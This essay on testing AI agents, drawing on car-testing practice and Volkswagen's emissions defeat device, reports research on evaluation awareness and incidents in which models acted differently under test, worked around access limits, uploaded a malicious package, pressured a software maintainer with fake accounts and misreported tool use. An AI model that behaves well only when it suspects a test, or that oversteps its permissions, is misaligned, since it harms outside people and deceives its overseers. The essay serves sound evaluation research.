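Agent testers can copy many digital environments almost exactly, which road testers can't do with roads. A shop can test an agent on the same order software it uses in its business, so it doesn't need to estimate how the software responds to a command, whereas an engineer simulating a car must estimate how tyres respond to a wet road.

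AISI did this with its own research platform, testing what an AI model could do against a staging deployment, a separate copy for trying out changes. AISI found and fixed several real faults, including one that would have let attackers impersonate other users. Since organisations normally build a staging copy from the same code as the original, a fault found in the copy is likely to be in the original too.

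This is a good reason to trust tests in which the whole task consists of software, such as repairing a program. But a shop can only imitate its bank's payment service or a courier's website, not copy them. It may also have to invent customer records to protect people's privacy, and these are likely to be tidier than real ones. Even familiar software can behave differently in a test. AISI had to turn off the Windows password protections in Zero Energy because they did not work well on its virtual machines.

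A perfect copy of the software also doesn't reproduce the people who use it. In Zhou's experiment, the agent, tools and database were the same for real and simulated customers, so the gap in success rates came from differences between the customers.

### Driving practices that transfer

Developers of agents with a single job can state a domain of use, much like a car's operational design domain. The shop could limit its refund agent to messages in English and payments of up to $100, and have staff handle everything else. It can enforce the payment limit by programming the refund tool to reject larger amounts, whereas a robotaxi has to detect heavy rain before it can avoid driving in it.

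Paired trials also carry over to AI agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents widely with simulated customers, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with real people. Testers should report whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions stay the same. If they choose the repeated tasks at random, they can also use the results to correct the simulated success rate, as they can with robots.

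As in domain randomization, testers can vary the environment, for example by making simulated customers impatient or forgetful, or by having tools time out. Seshadri and colleagues advise reporting results for several simulated customers instead of one. But different language models can share the same bias. In Zhou's study, most of the general-purpose models made the agent look more successful than it was with people.

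Monitoring after release is easier in some ways than with cars, because an agent's actions can leave a complete record. A shop could search its agent's records every night for double payments. Andon Labs turns the operating histories of real AI-run businesses into repeatable tests (Petersson, 2026, *Vending-Bench*). However, many of an agent's mistakes are harder to notice than a car crash. A customer who is wrongly denied a refund may give up, and one who gets too much has little reason to complain.

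### Where the comparison breaks down

The developer of a general model cannot state a domain of use so precisely, because it does not know which jobs people will give the model. Even a narrow job can be hard to limit. Anthropic's agent was supposed to sell snacks and other small goods, but its customers also raised questions of contract and employment law. The agent offered one employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the shop.

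Testers of general agents also have no settled list of scenarios. Engineers who test cars can draw on police reports, recordings of near-crashes and decades of traffic research. Comparable records for agents cover far fewer years, and the agents' tasks change as the models improve.

People also look for an agent's weaknesses. This makes importance sampling unreliable, because a trick for getting free goods from an agent has no stable frequency. Thousands of people might start using a previously unknown trick within a day of someone posting it online. Testers can still search for such tricks, as Anthropic's employees did, but they can't turn the number they find into a reliable failure rate.

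General agents also have no obvious equivalent of miles driven. Testers could count conversations, commands or hours, but a short chat about a kettle has little in common with GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy, which took a median of 15.4 hours. The calculation for cars still works for an agent with a single job. If a refund agent handles 3,000 typical conversations without a wrong payment, the shop can be 95% confident that its rate of wrong payments is below about 1 in 1,000 conversations.

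That result would not apply to the same model in another job, and a new version of the model would weaken it, just as a software update does for a car. To say whether the agent is safer than its human staff, the shop would also need to know how often they make wrong payments. Kalra and Paddock had national figures for human drivers, but a shop would probably have to collect its own.

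## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

Testers who use a physical simulator usually assume that a system given the same inputs behaves the same way. If the braking car receives the same speed and camera images from a simulator as from a road, its software sends the same command to the brakes. Testers therefore reproduce the inputs that matter for the task and leave out the rest.

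Testing in simulation works only if the system also ignores the details that testers treat as irrelevant. If it can use one of those details to tell a test from ordinary use, it may behave well in the test and badly in ordinary use. The policies for OpenAI's robot hand also inferred some properties of their simulator, but they used this information to do the same task better.

### Volkswagen's diesel software

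Regulators traditionally measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car's driven wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published second-by-second schedule of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised this test.

The EPA's notice of violation to Volkswagen listed the signals that the cars' software used to detect an emissions test: steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During the test, a car runs on rollers, follows a published speed schedule closely and doesn't need steering. When the signals matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a different setting, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The angle of the steering wheel doesn't affect engine emissions,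 so testers had no obvious reason to reproduce it.

Road tests had exposed the difference in 2014. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to fit portable analysers to three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone could not explain the excess.

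The measurements did not reveal the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and it updated the software in a recall that December. Californian officials tested the updated cars and still found too much nitrogen oxide. In September 2015, 16 months after the university published its results, Volkswagen admitted what the software did when regulators would not approve its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

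The European Union was already preparing a road test when the scandal broke, and from September 2017 new models had to pass it with portable analysers on board. At first, the road test allowed diesel cars to emit 168 mg/km, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km. The EPA warned manufacturers that it might test their cars under any conditions the cars could reasonably meet in normal use.

Road tests still contain cues that software could use to recognise them, such as the length of a European test trip (90 to 120 minutes) and its set shares of urban, rural and motorway driving. But software that cleaned up the exhaust on every such trip would also do so on many ordinary journeys, so the manufacturer would gain less by cheating.

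### Recognising a test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, partly because its training text includes descriptions of AI tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They separately measure whether a model can recognise a test, whether it says so without being asked, and whether it then acts differently.

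Needham and colleagues (2025) made an early measurement of how well language models recognize tests. They gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best of nine models scored 0.83 overall, compared with 0.92 for people. On transcripts of agents at work, it scored 0.95.

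Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer material. Their 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest among that developer's models. They also found that every model they used as a judge rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, whoever the user was. A study that takes its real conversations from one company's models and its tests from another's may therefore measure writing style.

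Signs of recognition also appear in models' internal signals. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could use these signals alone to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. A model can hold this information without using it, just as the braking car's computer might record the steering angle but not use it when braking.

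### Saying so

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can search this reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues recount that testers found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of a model's own aims). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 20% to 80% during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo Research describes a rise from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions of another model in a single training run.

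UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the highest figure. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Considering this possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true, and a cautious model might consider it often.

A model's silence does not show that it failed to notice the test, either. Li and colleagues report that models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but do not obviously behave as if they were unaware of them. Counting remarks also works only if testers can read and trust the model's reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's announcement, that many of the properties that make models easy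 to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

### Acting differently

The best evidence on behaviour comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested without changing the task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This shows that a language model can behave differently when it recognises a test and that testers can sometimes remove the difference, but in this case the researchers had created the difference themselves. Li and colleagues cite other work in which similar adjustments changed safety-related behaviour in models that nobody had trained this way.

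Other results suggest a weaker link between recognising a test and behaving differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on it vary independently. A high rate of recognition therefore doesn't show how much recognition changes behaviour.

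That effect probably differs between models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the chance to attack an uninvolved person's software project in a simulation. Six did so frequently, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. After reading its reasoning, the researchers think part of the improvement may come from Opus 5.5 suspecting more often that its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result.

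In Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, investigators with access to the model's internal signals judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the choices changed, or whether they changed for better or worse. This is a fair criticism, because the model's test results are too good if awareness made it more careful in those transcripts, and too bad if awareness made it more reckless.

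### What a good result is still worth

A good test result is weaker evidence of safety if the system can tell that it is being tested. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios, and the system suspects a test in 960 of them. It never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. The testers should expect about four failures, all in the other 40 runs, and would report a failure rate of about 0.4%. In real use, the rate would be close to 10% if the system rarely suspected a test.

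A second model might misbehave in 0.4% of all situations, whether or not it suspects a test. It would also fail about four times in 1,000 runs, but here the reported rate would be right. It might well consider the possibility of a test in 96% of cases too. The high rate of suspicion therefore means that the overall score cannot distinguish these two models, but it doesn't show that a good result is false.

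Testers can learn more by separating the runs with suspicion from those without. The first model's failures would all be among the 40 runs without suspicion, where the second model would be unlikely to have any. But this works only if the model's written reasoning reveals its suspicions and the 40 scenarios are otherwise like the rest. The scenarios that arouse no suspicion may also give the model the least reason to misbehave.

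### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model can also mistake real use for a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, and it labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Many of these seem to have come from people casually trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

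Even a small error rate matters when tests are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations are tests, and the model flags all of them along with about 5,400 real ones, fewer than 2% of the conversations it flags will be tests. These false alarms do little harm if suspicion makes the model more careful, but a model that considers tests harmless could act recklessly towards real people.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude models took on real websites, some run by American government agencies. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

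The report does not establish that a model mistook any of these sites for a test. Anthropic attributes most of the actions to persistence, in which a model that can't finish a task as given works around the restriction when it should stop. A model can do this even when it correctly identifies the website as real.

Cybersecurity tests provide clearer examples. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. A second model tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake.

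Anthropic first explained the incidents by what the models appeared to believe, but later withdrew that explanation as too strong. When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same computer output without the preceding work, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Adding clues that the system was real barely changed the model's actions until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let it continue.

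AISI had a similar incident in July, in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it, and called the people involved "personas".

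Järviniemi and colleagues then resumed the task in a simulation, adding to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had no part in the test. With about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A mistaken belief about the maintainer is therefore a poor explanation for the original attack, although the model may have noticed that the later runs were simulated.

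In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked their security and monitoring. According to a summary by the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), the company thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures on websites. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that now blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also added a test that can be solved only by going outside the permitted systems.

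### Making tests more realistic

One remedy is to remove the cues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 relied heavily on obvious ones, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Developers can remove these easily.

Simulated tools are harder to pass off as real. The OpenAI team had a language model imitate tools in coding tasks, then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

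That result comes from one judge, and a later model might notice what GPT-5.4 missed. Some situations also look suspicious however carefully testers build them. An unsupervised agent that finds a manager's password and a motive for using it in one afternoon has good reason to suspect a test. Real internet access would make a cyber test more convincing, but AISI's incident shows that it may also harm people outside the test.

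### Building tests from real use

Developers can avoid many cues by starting from real users' past conversations. OpenAI, which called its earlier tests of this kind production evaluations, removes identifying details from a conversation and cuts it off after one of the user's messages. A new model then writes the next response, and another model checks it for misbehaviour. The table compares the results for GPT-5.2 with those from conventional tests.

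| Source of the transcript | GPT-5.2 classified it as a test | Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test | It reasoned about how it was being overseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests built from real use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The first two rows will look somewhat alike because everything except the last response comes from a real conversation. This similarity is also an advantage, because a model that behaved well whenever a conversation looked like one of these tests would also behave well in many ordinary conversations. The same applies to a car on a European road test.

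The method covers only what users have already done. OpenAI left out business customers, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software, so the main results provide little evidence about those cases. If a new model can book flights and the old one couldn't, the old conversations will contain few situations in which the new model could book the wrong flight. As with road miles, even a million conversations will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

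### Comparing predictions with behaviour after release

A developer can also publish the failure rates it expects, then measure the actual rates once people are using the model. Williams and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

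The method was most useful when behaviour changed. For forbidden content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

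The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the real product. The researchers estimate that their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the product.

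A forecast can match the measured outcome and still be wrong, because both depend on the same grader's labels. If the grader can't detect a certain kind of deception, the measured rate will be low both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. Users may also be harmed before anyone discovers that a forecast was wrong.

A university used its own analysers to catch Volkswagen, but outside researchers can't usually obtain an AI company's recent conversations. Williams and colleagues so repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. With the public data, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.
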